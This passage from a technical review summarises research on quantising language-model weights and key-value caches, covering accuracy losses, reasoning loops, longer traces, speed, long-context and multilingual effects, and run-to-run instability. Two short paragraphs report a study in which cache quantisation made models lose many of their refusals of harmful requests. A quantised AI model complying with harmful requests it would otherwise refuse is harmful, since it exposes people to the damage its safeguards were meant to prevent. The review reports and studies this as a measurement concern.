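The newest of these methods, *SealKV* (Balın, December 2026), waits until a block of tokens is complete and then subtracts from each channel an offset that neighbouring tokens share. In the three-key example above, subtracting 9.6 from channel 1 would leave numbers between −0.6 and 0.6, whereas rotation would only spread the 9.6 over the other channels. Adding this step to three existing methods raised their scores on a retrieval test with GPT-OSS-120B by up to 32 points.

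SealKV then uses trellis coding, in which each number's level depends on the bits of neighbouring numbers as well as its own. This makes many more levels available than the four in simple 2-bit rounding, without using more bits. The encoder searches for the sequence of bits that best fits the whole series. Balın reports practically no loss at 3 bits or more. At 2 bits, the cache is 6.6 times smaller, and the smallest loss was 0.37 points, with Qwen3-14B. With texts of 64,000 tokens, the maximum generation speed with the 2-bit cache was 3.44 times that with a 16-bit cache.

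All four research groups tested a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Method | How it limits the harm | Bits per number | Test | 16-bit cache | With the method | With 2-bit KIVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM-KVQ | Rounds as late as possible | 2 at the end, plus scales | AIME 2024, R1 version of Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 63.3 | 48.1 |
| MixKVQ | Gives important key channels more bits | 2.3 | Average of four reasoning tests, R1 version of Qwen-14B | 64.7 | 63.1 | 55.4 |
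| KVarN | Restores the length of each key | 2.3 | MATH500, Phi-4-14B | 84.9 | 84.8 | 74.4 |
| SealKV | Removes shared offsets and codes numbers jointly | About 2.4 | Qwen3-14B | – | 0.37 points lower | – |

The table shows that the loss at about 2 bits depends heavily on the method, and that most of the loss with KIVI is avoidable. It cannot be used to rank the methods, because the tests and models differ.

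Results for older methods also vary between studies. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 2-bit KVQuant lowered the MATH500 score of the R1 version of Qwen-14B from 93.6 to 11.0 per cent. In tests by Muller and colleagues, it lowered the score of Phi-4-14B from 84.9 to 72.3 per cent. The models differ, but such a large gap suggests the two groups also used different versions or settings of KVQuant. A new method's lead over an older one can therefore partly reflect how well the researchers set up the older one.

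### 8-bit and 4-bit caches in common software

Most people who quantise the cache use 8 bits, which is much safer. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested the FP8 option of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. This option stores the cache in FP8 and also does the attention multiplications in that format. They used the simplest setting, with a fixed scale of 1 and no calibration.

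| Model | Test | Share of the 16-bit cache's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning version | Four reasoning tests | At least 97% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Four reasoning tests | At least 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Recall from texts of up to 128,000 tokens | 97–98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Recall from texts of up to 256,000 tokens | 94–98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Recall from texts of up to 1 million tokens | About 100% |

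The figures are for H100 chips, and the ranges cover versions of each model with 16-bit and FP8 weights. Kimi-K2.5, which uses a different type of attention, did slightly worse at every text length. Kübler and colleagues recommend calibrating the scales in such cases.

With an earlier version of the software, accuracy at finding a sentence in 128,000 tokens of text fell from 91 per cent with a 16-bit cache to 13 per cent with FP8. The loss came from adding up the weighted values, not from rounding the cache. With more than 100,000 tokens, the H100 chip did not keep the running total precisely enough. Similarly, if a total of 1,000 is kept to only four digits, adding 0.3 leaves it at 1,000 however often the addition is repeated. Kübler and colleagues changed the software to move partial sums into a more precise part of the chip's memory, which raised accuracy to 89 per cent. A collapse in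 accuracy with a quantised cache can therefore be due to a software fault, and it may appear only in long texts.

FP8's speed advantage also depends on how many tokens are in the cache. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, each additional cached token added 54 per cent as much time per generated token with FP8 as with 16 bits. Below about 7,000 tokens, however, FP8 was slightly slower because converting the numbers takes time.

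Users of llama.cpp can choose between 8-bit and 4-bit caches. The newsletter localbench, in *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, compared both with a 16-bit cache on about 250,000 tokens of text, leaving the weights unquantised. The program rotated the numbers before rounding them. With an 8-bit cache, the KL divergence was:

| Model | Type | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Uses all parameters | 0.108 |
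| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Mixture of experts | 0.377 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Uses all parameters | 0.024 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 0.039 |

The models are of similar size, but quantising the cache damaged the Gemma models much more than the Qwen models. A 4-bit cache produced a KL divergence of 0.087 to 0.117 in the Qwen models, about the same as an 8-bit cache produced in Gemma 4 31B. KL divergences are not strictly comparable between models, but the damage to Gemma also shows in its choice of tokens. With a 4-bit cache, the 26B Gemma model's most probable token was the same as before the cache was quantised at only 68 per cent of positions.

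Qwen degraded mostly on long documents, where the KL divergence reached 0.581 with a 4-bit cache, while Gemma degraded on every kind of text. A mixture-of-experts design was associated with much greater damage in Gemma but only slightly greater damage in Qwen, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These figures leave out the effect of a wrong token on what the model writes next, because localbench measured predictions on fixed text.

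Some developers now design models to use a low-precision cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists a 4-bit floating-point cache among the model's design features. Results from quantising a finished model may not apply to such models.

### Model size and cache errors

The evidence that larger models lose less from quantisation is much weaker for the cache than for weights. The broadest cache comparison that supports this pattern is by Zhang and colleagues, who averaged results from four tests of mathematics, science and programming. All the models they compared are from DeepSeek's R1 series.

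| Model | 16-bit cache | KIVI, 4 bits | KIVI, 2 bits | Share kept at 2 bits | MixKVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 52.1 | 47.4 | 41.6 | 80% | 48.5 (3.4 bits) |
| Llama-8B | 53.8 | 49.2 | 43.1 | 80% | 51.9 (2.7 bits) |
| Qwen-14B | 64.7 | 61.4 | 55.4 | 86% | 63.1 (2.3 bits) |
| Qwen-32B | 67.8 | 63.8 | 58.9 | 87% | 66.0 (2.3 bits) |

With 2-bit KIVI, the losses were 10.5, 10.7, 9.3 and 9.0 points, so the two larger models lost slightly less. They also needed fewer bits with MixKVQ, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models withstand compression better. But the trend does not hold on every test. On the AIME problems, the 32B model lost 15 points and the 8B model lost 10, although with 60 problems, chance could easily explain this difference. At 4 bits, the 14B model lost less than the 32B model.

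Liu and colleagues found no steady trend. They generated 16 answers to each AIME problem, so their scores are less subject to chance than those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | 16-bit cache | KIVI, 2 bits | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 version of Qwen-7B | 41.0 | 32.1 | 78% |
| R1 version of Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| R1 version of Qwen-32B | 72.1 | 64.0 | 89% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.5 | 61.3 | 78% |
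| R1 version of Llama-70B | 69.1 | 51.9 | 75% |

The R1 version of Qwen-32B kept the largest share of its score in both studies. But QwQ-32B, another Qwen reasoning model of the same size, kept no more of its score than the 7B model, and the 70B model kept even less. Differences in training can therefore matter as much as a fourfold difference in size. The 14B model did much worse in the tests by Liu and colleagues than in those by Zhang and colleagues, probably in part because Liu and colleagues used one scale for every 128 numbers instead of every 32.

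The quantisation method can change which model loses more accuracy. In tests by Muller and colleagues, KIVI lowered Phi-4-14B's score on MATH500 by 10.5 points and Qwen3-4B's by only 4.8, while KVarN lowered the 14B model's score by 0.1 points and the 4B model's by 3.4. The two models come from different families, so neither result isolates the effect of size. They do show that a large loss with one method does not mean a model is inherently fragile.

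These results differ from the clearer pattern for 4-bit weights, possibly because keys and values are activations. Rounding activations generally did more harm in the larger OPT and BLOOM models. Larger models also have more layers in which cache errors can build up. No study has measured how much either factor contributes.

Cache quantisation also affects safety behaviour differently in different model families. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured how often 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters refused harmful requests. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by as much as four bits between families, so they found no bit-width that was safe for every model. Perplexity was a poor warning of lost refusals, since Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals when its perplexity had risen by only 3 per cent.

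## Repetition, overlong reasoning and failure to stop

Quantised reasoning models can write several times as much as the originals. Some repeat one passage until they reach the token limit, and some work out the right answer but never give it. Full-precision models have the same faults, though less often. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined whole reasoning traces to find out what quantisation adds.

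### How text falls into a loop

A model divides its logits by a number called the temperature, then converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, and at zero the program always picks the top one, which is called greedy decoding.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition changes these probabilities. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, fed it 100 copies of a sentence in a row, and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. After a single earlier copy, more than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable. Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off, even when the "sentence" was a string of random words. The probabilities rose faster for sentences that were probable from the start, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

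The model probably learns to copy earlier text because names and set phrases recur in ordinary writing, so copying them often predicts the next word correctly. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence that certain neurons support this copying and become more active with each repetition.

Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the program samples from the model's probabilities. The chance of another complete copy is the product of the 20 token probabilities:

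| Probability of each token | Chance of another complete copy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Sampling therefore usually prevents a loop early on, but rarely ends one that has run for a while. Greedy decoding copies the whole sentence once each of its tokens is the most probable choice, even if each has a probability of only 50 per cent. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), the loop then continues until it reaches an outside limit, such as the maximum number of tokens.

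Attention helps keep the loop stable. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops, and found that some attention heads concentrated on a short stretch of recent text. Each repetition adds nearly identical keys and values to the cache. Because attention scores depend on the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, the scores are almost the same one cycle later, and so is the output. Removing the repeated stretch from the cache reduced the share of runs with loops by more than 90 percentage points, which is good evidence that the cached copies sustain the loop. Smaller models fell into loops earlier and more often.

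### Loops in full-precision reasoning models

Reasoning models are especially prone to loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested unquantised models on AIME competition problems and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek's R1 version of Qwen-1.5B looped in 76 per cent of responses and the 32B version in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, but QwQ-32B, whose output it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4 per cent. Harder problems also caused more loops. The researchers conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause, since a perfect imitation would loop no more than the original.

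They describe two ways in which this can happen. In the first, the right next step is hard to identify, while repeating or restarting is easy. Suppose the training text restarts with probability p and otherwise takes the right step. A model that cannot tell the right step from n − 1 others gives each of the n steps a probability of

(1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each step has a 14 per cent probability and restarting still has 30 per cent, so greedy decoding always restarts. Small transformers trained to find paths through a graph behaved similarly. Sampling at a temperature of 1 largely ended their loops, but their paths were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

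The other cause is a small error that recurs. When several steps are equally good, a model may give the same one a slightly higher probability each time it returns to that point. In another version of the graph task, greedy decoding found the goal in 44 per cent of cases because it kept trying the same few paths, while sampling found it in about 99 per cent.

Quantisation could plausibly worsen both problems. Rounding errors may make the right step harder to distinguish from the wrong ones. Because the rounded weights stay fixed, these errors may also favour the same wrong step whenever similar text recurs. But Pipis and colleagues did not test quantised models, so this link is conjecture.

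### Qwen3 at 4 and 2 bits

Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, measured how often quantised models loop. They compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with quantised copies on nine tests of mathematics, science and common sense, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They counted a loop when a sequence of 20 tokens appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens. They also recorded the length of each trace, the position of the first readable answer, whether the trace reached the limit, and whether the model ended its reasoning with the usual marker.

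At 4 bits, the models still finished their reasoning. With weights and activations in NVFP4, the 32B model's average accuracy fell from 86.2 to 85.3 per cent and the 8B model's from 84.8 to 80.9, and practically every trace closed normally. With 2-bit weights from a GPTQ-style method, the results on the 500 problems of MATH-500 were very different:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 16 bits | 92.4% | 93.0% |
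| Accuracy at 2 bits | 17.2% | 65.0% |
| 2-bit traces with a loop | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 2-bit traces that reached the limit | 93.4% | 13.2% |
| 2-bit traces that closed the reasoning | 23.6% | 84.2% |
| Average length at 2 bits | 28,814 tokens | 7,325 tokens |

Greedy decoding raised the 32B model's loop rate to 28.8 per cent and lowered its accuracy to 60.6 per cent. Temperature made little difference in the 8B model because nearly every trace looped anyway.

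The smaller model lost much more, although two models are weak evidence for a rule about size. The 32B model also did far better than the 14B model that collapsed at 2 bits in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Size cannot be the only reason, because even the 8B model in the new study kept 55 per cent of its score on the easier problems of GSM8K. The new study's 2-bit copies were evidently better than the one Zhou and colleagues tested.

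Across the combinations of model and test, the change in loop rate from 16 to 2 bits correlated at −0.85 with the change in accuracy. The correlation was −0.83 for reaching the limit and −0.73 for trace length. This is strong evidence that loops and wrong answers occur together, but it does not show that loops cause the wrong answers, because a badly damaged model might both loop and reason poorly. All the data also come from two models, so the large gap between them contributes to the correlation.

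Some damage occurred without loops. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the 2-bit 32B model lost 11 points even though it finished 98 per cent of its reasoning traces.

### No answer, or an answer the model does not settle on

Alimaskina and colleagues divide the loops into two groups. In a path-finding failure, the model starts repeating itself before writing a readable answer. In a commitment failure, it writes an answer but keeps checking or restating it. Both became more common at 2 bits. The 32B model looped mostly on the harder tests, while the 8B model looped on almost all of them.

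A test with a short token limit cuts loops off early, which makes a 2-bit model look more efficient than it is. Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond science questions with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. As the limit rose, the 16-bit model became more accurate and wrote a smaller share of its trace after its first answer. The 2-bit model's accuracy hardly changed, but its traces became much longer, and more of the text came after the first answer.

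The researchers then tried two repairs. In the first, the 16-bit model writes a short plan for the 2-bit model to follow. The second, which they call loop rescue, stops the 2-bit model when it detects a loop. If the 2-bit model has already written an answer, loop rescue returns it. Otherwise, the 16-bit model solves the problem from the beginning.

| Model and test | 16 bits | 2 bits | With a plan | With loop rescue | With both |
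|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 92.4 | 17.2 | 26.4 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 96.1 | 52.7 | 65.7 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 80.6 | 73.2 | 87.2 |
| 32B, AIME 2026 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| 32B, WinoGrande | 88.5 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

The rise from 17.2 to 74.2 per cent overstates what the 2-bit 8B model could solve, because it includes problems solved by the full-precision model when the 2-bit model looped without an answer. Alimaskina and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from each route, but they attribute most of the shortening in the worst cases, including this one, to the full-precision reruns. The plan, which left the solving to the 2-bit model, added only 9 points. The 8B model therefore seems to have lost much of its ability on these problems, as one would expect if parts of the network break down at 2 bits.

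The evidence that ability survives 2-bit quantisation is stronger for the 32B model. A short plan raised its MATH-500 score by almost 16 points, so the 2-bit model could still carry out many solutions that it failed to organise by itself. The plan also supplied some of the full-precision model's insight, so the gain overstates how much ability the 2-bit model had kept. Neither repair helped much on WinoGrande, where the reasoning traces already ended normally.

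### "Wait" and "But" at uncertain points

At 3 bits, models more often reach the right answer and then abandon it. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied this in five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. In one of their examples, the original model and its 3-bit copy both reach the answer 255. The original then stops, while the copy keeps starting new lines of reasoning and never finishes.

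The clearest case is DeepSeek's R1 version of Qwen-1.5B. Quantising it to 3 bits with AWQ lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent and lengthened its average reasoning trace from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors, after adjusting its prompt until its labels matched human labels more than 95 per cent of the time.

| | 16 bits | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ with certain words suppressed |
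|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the right answer but did not give it | 19 | 139 | 58 |
| All other errors | 53 | 126 | 136 |
| Total errors out of 500 | 72 | 265 | 194 |

Abandoned answers increased sevenfold and made up just over half of the errors at 3 bits. But other errors also more than doubled, so the model got worse at finding the answer as well as at stopping.

Lotfi and colleagues gave the original and quantised models the same preceding text and calculated the KL divergence between them at each position. They then averaged it for each token that the quantised model chose. The average was highest for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest for mathematical symbols and formatting. It also rose with the original model's uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

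As with flipped test answers, a small error matters most where the leading choices are almost equally probable. Words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens at these uncertain positions as at confident ones. Quantisation may therefore affect "Wait" only as it affects any close decision. Lotfi and colleagues note that pruning or other changes to a model might have the same effect.

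KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not whether a word becomes more or less likely, so they also tested the words directly by subtracting a fixed amount, at every step, from the logits of 50 words that express hesitation or a change of direction. In the 1.5B model, averaged over six quantised versions and five tests, this shortened the traces by 12 to 23 per cent and kept or slightly improved accuracy. Suppressing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Suppressing the tokens with the lowest KL divergence lengthened the traces by up to 41 per cent, and making the hesitation words more likely lengthened them by up to 445 per cent.

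This is good causal evidence that these words control much of the length of a trace, but weaker evidence that they explain the damage from quantisation. Suppressing them also shortened the traces of the unquantised models by 6 to 10 per cent, and usually made those models more accurate. In the 3-bit 1.5B model, suppression removed only 71 of the 193 additional errors, even at the best strength that Lotfi and colleagues tried.

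### Which models write more

The lengthening was far greater in the smallest model. With 3-bit AWQ, Lotfi and colleagues found the following averages over five tests:

| Model | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 3 bits | Share kept | Increase in trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 version of Qwen-1.5B | 48.5 | 29.0 | 60% | 150% |
| R1 version of Qwen-7B | 63.5 | 57.3 | 90% | 22% |
| R1 version of Llama-8B | 61.3 | 46.8 | 76% | 5% |
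| R1 version of Qwen-14B | 70.7 | 66.7 | 94% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 | 72.9 | 92% | 6% |

Across 28 combinations of model and quantisation method, larger losses of accuracy generally went with longer traces. But longer traces do not explain the Llama model's loss. Its accuracy on AIME problems fell from 44.4 to 12.2 per cent, while its average trace grew only from 14,500 to 14,800 tokens.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of settings in models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights, a 4-bit cache, or 8 bits for weights, activations and cache, reasoning traces were about as long as the unquantised models'. They grew longer with 3-bit weights or with 4 bits for weights, activations and cache, and the increase was largest in the 1.5B model. Accuracy followed a similar pattern. With 3-bit AWQ, the R1 versions of Qwen kept 66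 per cent of their average score at 1.5B, 89 per cent at 7B, 93 per cent at 14B and 96 per cent at 32B.

Models of the same size also lost different amounts. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME problems, while the R1 version of Qwen-32B lost 10. QwQ learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and the R1 version learned by imitating a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation produces more robust models, but one pair of models is not enough to establish this. Certain small models also have extreme values in the layers that produce keys and values, which can cause large losses with a 4-bit cache. With the QuaRot method, the 7B model's average fell from 63.3 to 6.3 per cent for this reason. A simplified version of KVQuant, which handled those values differently, kept it at 61.6.

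Liu and colleagues also controlled reasoning length by cutting the reasoning short or adding "Wait" to extend it. Longer reasoning generally improved accuracy but helped quantised models less than the originals. The researchers suspect that errors accumulate over the additional tokens, as they can in a quantised cache, but this experiment did not measure those errors.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* reports longer traces even at 4 bits. The table shows the average increase over six reasoning tests.

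| Weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 43% | 43% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 8% | 14% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 12% | 4% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 276% | 33% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 49% | 19% |

The larger model had a clear advantage only at 3 bits. At 4 bits, the quantisation method mattered more than model size. With 4-bit AWQ, Qwen3-4B's output was 8 per cent longer but no less accurate, so a test of accuracy alone would miss the extra length.

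Different sampling settings may explain part of the disagreement about 4-bit quantisation. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, while the Qwen3 experiments used greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely. The two studies also tested different models.

Some of the additional text was repetition. On programming problems, most 3-bit traces had more steps than the originals and a larger share of steps that closely resembled another step in the same trace. This measure somewhat exaggerates the change, because a longer trace gives each step more chances to resemble another. Penalising every token that had already appeared shortened the traces but often lowered accuracy. Instructing the 4-bit model not to restate earlier work shortened its traces by 30 per cent, but its accuracy on the programming problems fell from 90 to 81 per cent.

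### When extra tokens cancel the gain in speed

The time a model takes to answer is roughly

time = number of tokens / tokens per second

A quantised model that generates tokens 1.3 times as fast saves no time if its reasoning traces are also 1.3 times as long. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* reports such a case for Qwen3-4B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Quantising the weights to 4 bits made token generation 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in a separate speed test, but the tasks took 292 seconds instead of 285. With GPTQ, the traces on these tasks were 28 per cent longer, which is enough to explain such a result.

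The effect was much larger at 2 bits. With one request at a time, Alimaskina and colleagues measured 1.6 times as many tokens per second from the 8B model and 3 times as many from the 32B model. They then sorted combinations of model and test into four groups by how badly 2-bit weights affected them, and estimated the total speed for each group.

| Effect of 2-bit weights | Speed relative to 16 bits | With loop rescue |
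|---|---|---|
| Little change | 2.59 times | 3.40 times |
| Lower accuracy, but traces close normally | 1.63 times | 3.08 times |
| Unstable traces | 0.23 times | 2.21 times |
| Collapse | 0.44 times | 1.09 times |

In the group with unstable traces, which includes most of the 8B model's tests, the average trace grew from 1,792 to 12,222 tokens. The 2-bit models therefore took more than four times as long as the originals, despite generating each token faster. Loop rescue restored most of the speed in this group, but in cases of collapse it saved little time because the full-precision model had to redo so many problems.

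Even a small increase in output length can cause long delays on a busy server, because each request occupies memory and processing time until it ends. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* reports that in a test of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 64 requests at once, making reasoning traces 10 per cent longer cut completed requests per second by about 15 per cent. For the slowest tenth of users, the minimum wait for the first visible word of an answer rose from 1,050 seconds to 1,400.

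## Which answers get worse, in test suites and in live services

Quantisation can make a model worse at handling long documents or languages other than English without affecting its answers to short English questions. People who use a model through an online service may also find it hard to tell whether quantisation is to blame for poor answers, because the provider may not disclose it and other differences between services can look like quantisation damage.

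### Long documents and other languages

Mekala and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each quantised in five ways, on 9,700 examples. The tasks included finding facts in long texts, checking claims about novels, and writing biographies and short stories.

| Method | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FP8 and 8-bit GPTQ | Less than 1 each |
| 4-bit AWQ | 1.8 |
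| 4-bit GPTQ | 2.7 |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 6.9 |

The NF4 figure is a poor guide to how a typical model fares, because Llama-3.1-70B's 32-point loss alone adds 6.4 points to the average.

The losses also depended on the length of the input. In RULER, a model must find pieces of information hidden in English texts of 8,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. The task is the same at each length, so only the effect of length is being compared. Models quantised to 8 bits stayed close to their original scores, but those quantised to 4 bits lost more as the texts grew. At 128,000 tokens, their average loss on such retrieval tests was as high as 23 points, depending on the method. Mekala and colleagues suggest that small errors in how models mark a token's position may accumulate over long texts, but they did not test this.

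Losses were smaller when the models judged pairs of claims about whole novels, but this is weak evidence that quantisation does less damage on such questions. The unquantised models got both claims in a pair right only about 30 per cent of the time, and guessing gives 25 per cent, so they had little accuracy to lose.

In ONERULER, the retrieval test in 26 languages, no group of languages lost more than 1.3 points with 8 bits. With 4 bits, English lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points, depending on the method. Other languages lost up to 4.7 points with AWQ, 3.8 with GPTQ and 14 with NF4. Much of the NF4 loss again comes from one model, Llama-3.1-70B, whose 59-point loss on this test adds almost 12 points to the average. With AWQ and GPTQ, the additional loss outside English was less than 3 points.

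Scores did not always fall most in the languages with the least text on Wikipedia. Under NF4, they fell 8.4 points in those languages, compared with 14 points in languages other than English that have more Wikipedia text. Mekala and colleagues also did not find consistently larger losses for non-Latin scripts, although they cite an earlier study that did.

Larger Qwen models generally lost less in these tests. The 7B model declined noticeably, while the 32B and 72B models mostly kept their scores. The Llama models do not fit this pattern. The same quantised copy could also do well on one long-text task and badly on another. For example, the 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.1 points on the claims about novels but had no similar loss on the retrieval tests.

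### Facts and refusals

Mekala and colleagues also had the models write biographies of 100 people and checked the claims in them. At 8 bits, the models scored within a point of the unquantised originals. At 4 bits, scores fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points, but only the drop with NF4 was statistically significant.

Most of the decline came from answers without any checkable claim, which score zero, rather than from additional false statements. Llama-3.1-70B gave such empty answers for 29 per cent of the people at 16 bits, 30 per cent in FP8 and 52 per cent in NF4.

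A trivia test shows more clearly the precision at which models lose facts. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 quantised copies of Qwen3.6 27B on 1,400 questions with seven levels of obscurity. One of the easiest questions is about the strait between Sicily and mainland Italy, and one of the hardest is about the year a small Spanish bridge opened. The original model correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the easiest questions, 38 per cent at the fourth level and 4 per cent at the seventh.

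Copies with 5 or more bits per weight did as well as the original. Accuracy was lower at 3 bits and fell further at 2 bits, and the models lost the most obscure facts first. But in the biographies, scores fell most for the best-known people. These results are compatible because the models knew little about the obscure people to begin with, so their scores on them were already low and could not fall much.

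Migdał also plotted the trivia scores of other models against their size. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 points higher, so a 5-point loss from quantisation is about what one would expect from halving the model's size. Among the 55 quantised copies, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as KL divergence rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Nikolić and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between KL divergence and general test scores. Trivia may measure lost information more directly, since a model can rarely work out an obscure date by reasoning.

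There is less evidence on refusals. Mekala and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that disagree about whether 4-bit quantisation makes a model less safe. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured how many refusals of harmful requests were lost when the cache was quantised, but quantising the weights may have a different effect. The empty biographies do not show whether a model will refuse harmful requests, because a model that withholds facts about a person may still comply with such a request.

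### One model from 16 bits to 1

Many people run quantised models on their own computers, usually with ready-made files. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) tested such files with llama.cpp on science questions (GPQA Diamond), instruction following (IFBench) and 89 programming tasks that the model carries out through a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1). The key-value cache stayed at 16 bits throughout. The file sizes show that the files use more bits per weight than their labels state.

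| Label | File size | Average bits per weight | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 29 GB | 8.4 | No clear loss | No clear loss | Not tested |
| 4-bit | 17 GB | 4.9 | No clear loss | No clear loss | No clear loss |
| 2-bit | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | Slightly lower | No clear loss | Clearly lower |
| 1-bit | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | About chance | – | – |

The 4-bit copy matched the 55 GB original on programming tasks, which rules out a large loss but not a small one, because a pass rate of 70 per cent on 89 tasks has a standard error of almost 5 points.

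The 2-bit copy took as many turns as the original on the programming tasks that both solved, but generated about a quarter more tokens. At 1 bit, longer reasoning lowered the GPQA score.

The model's reasoning-effort setting affected its GPQA score far more than quantisation to 4 bits did. Someone who runs a 4-bit copy at low effort and compares it with published results could therefore blame quantisation for a loss that the setting caused. File names can also mislead, because Unsloth, the company that made the tested files, replaced most of them on 19 August 2026 without changing their names.

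These tests show that a 27B model can tolerate about 5 bits per weight in both long programming tasks and short questions. Because they used a single model, they cannot show whether model size matters.

### Different answers from the same quantised model

Dutta and colleagues found that quantised models answer some test questions differently from the original model. A quantised model can also give different answers to the same request, depending on what the server has kept in memory.

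An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, sends its whole transcript again at each step. To save time, servers reuse the keys and values they have already computed for that text. This would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, that change can reverse their ranking, and one different tool call can alter the rest of the task.

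*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures the effect on 80 tool-use tasks with about ten requests each, using greedy decoding and processing one request at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten combinations of model, weight format and software. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B's output often differed from its output without reuse. The table gives averages over ten task orders in llama.cpp, and the typical shift in the gap between the two highest logits.

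| Weights | Tasks in which the output changed | Median shift in the gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8 bits | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4 bits | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3 bits | 77.1% | 0.14 |

Near-ties, where the gap was below 0.1 logits, made up around 0.6 per cent of tokens at every precision. Most of the difference therefore comes from larger shifts rather than more near-ties.

A further test indicates that the program's routines for quantised weights, rather than the rounded weights themselves, caused most of the additional instability. The test converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers, almost without changing their values, and ran them through the program's 16-bit routines. The output then changed in 33.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 81.9 per cent for the ordinary 4-bit copy and 37.5 per cent for the original model on the same task orders. The routines for quantised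 weights also round the activations to 8 bits, which could enlarge a small difference, but the test did not isolate this step.

Two runs that both reuse earlier text can also differ. By default, llama.cpp stores past conversations and reuses the most similar one. The 4-bit model's second run differed from its first in 31 of 80 tasks with this store on, but in only one task with it off. When the server was restored to the same state each time, the results matched exactly. Earlier requests can therefore cause differences that look random.

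None of this shows that the answers got worse. The models solved at most 19 per cent of the tool-use tasks, too few for a useful comparison of success rates. On 500 school mathematics problems, reuse changed the wording of 45.4 per cent of the 4-bit model's answers, but only 12 switched between right and wrong. Nine became right and three became wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

The larger model was less stable. At 4 bits with llama.cpp's default settings, reuse changed the output in 91.2 per cent of tasks for Qwen2.5-14B and 75.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures come from one run of each model on one set of tasks, and they measure stability, not accuracy.

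### What audits of online services can detect

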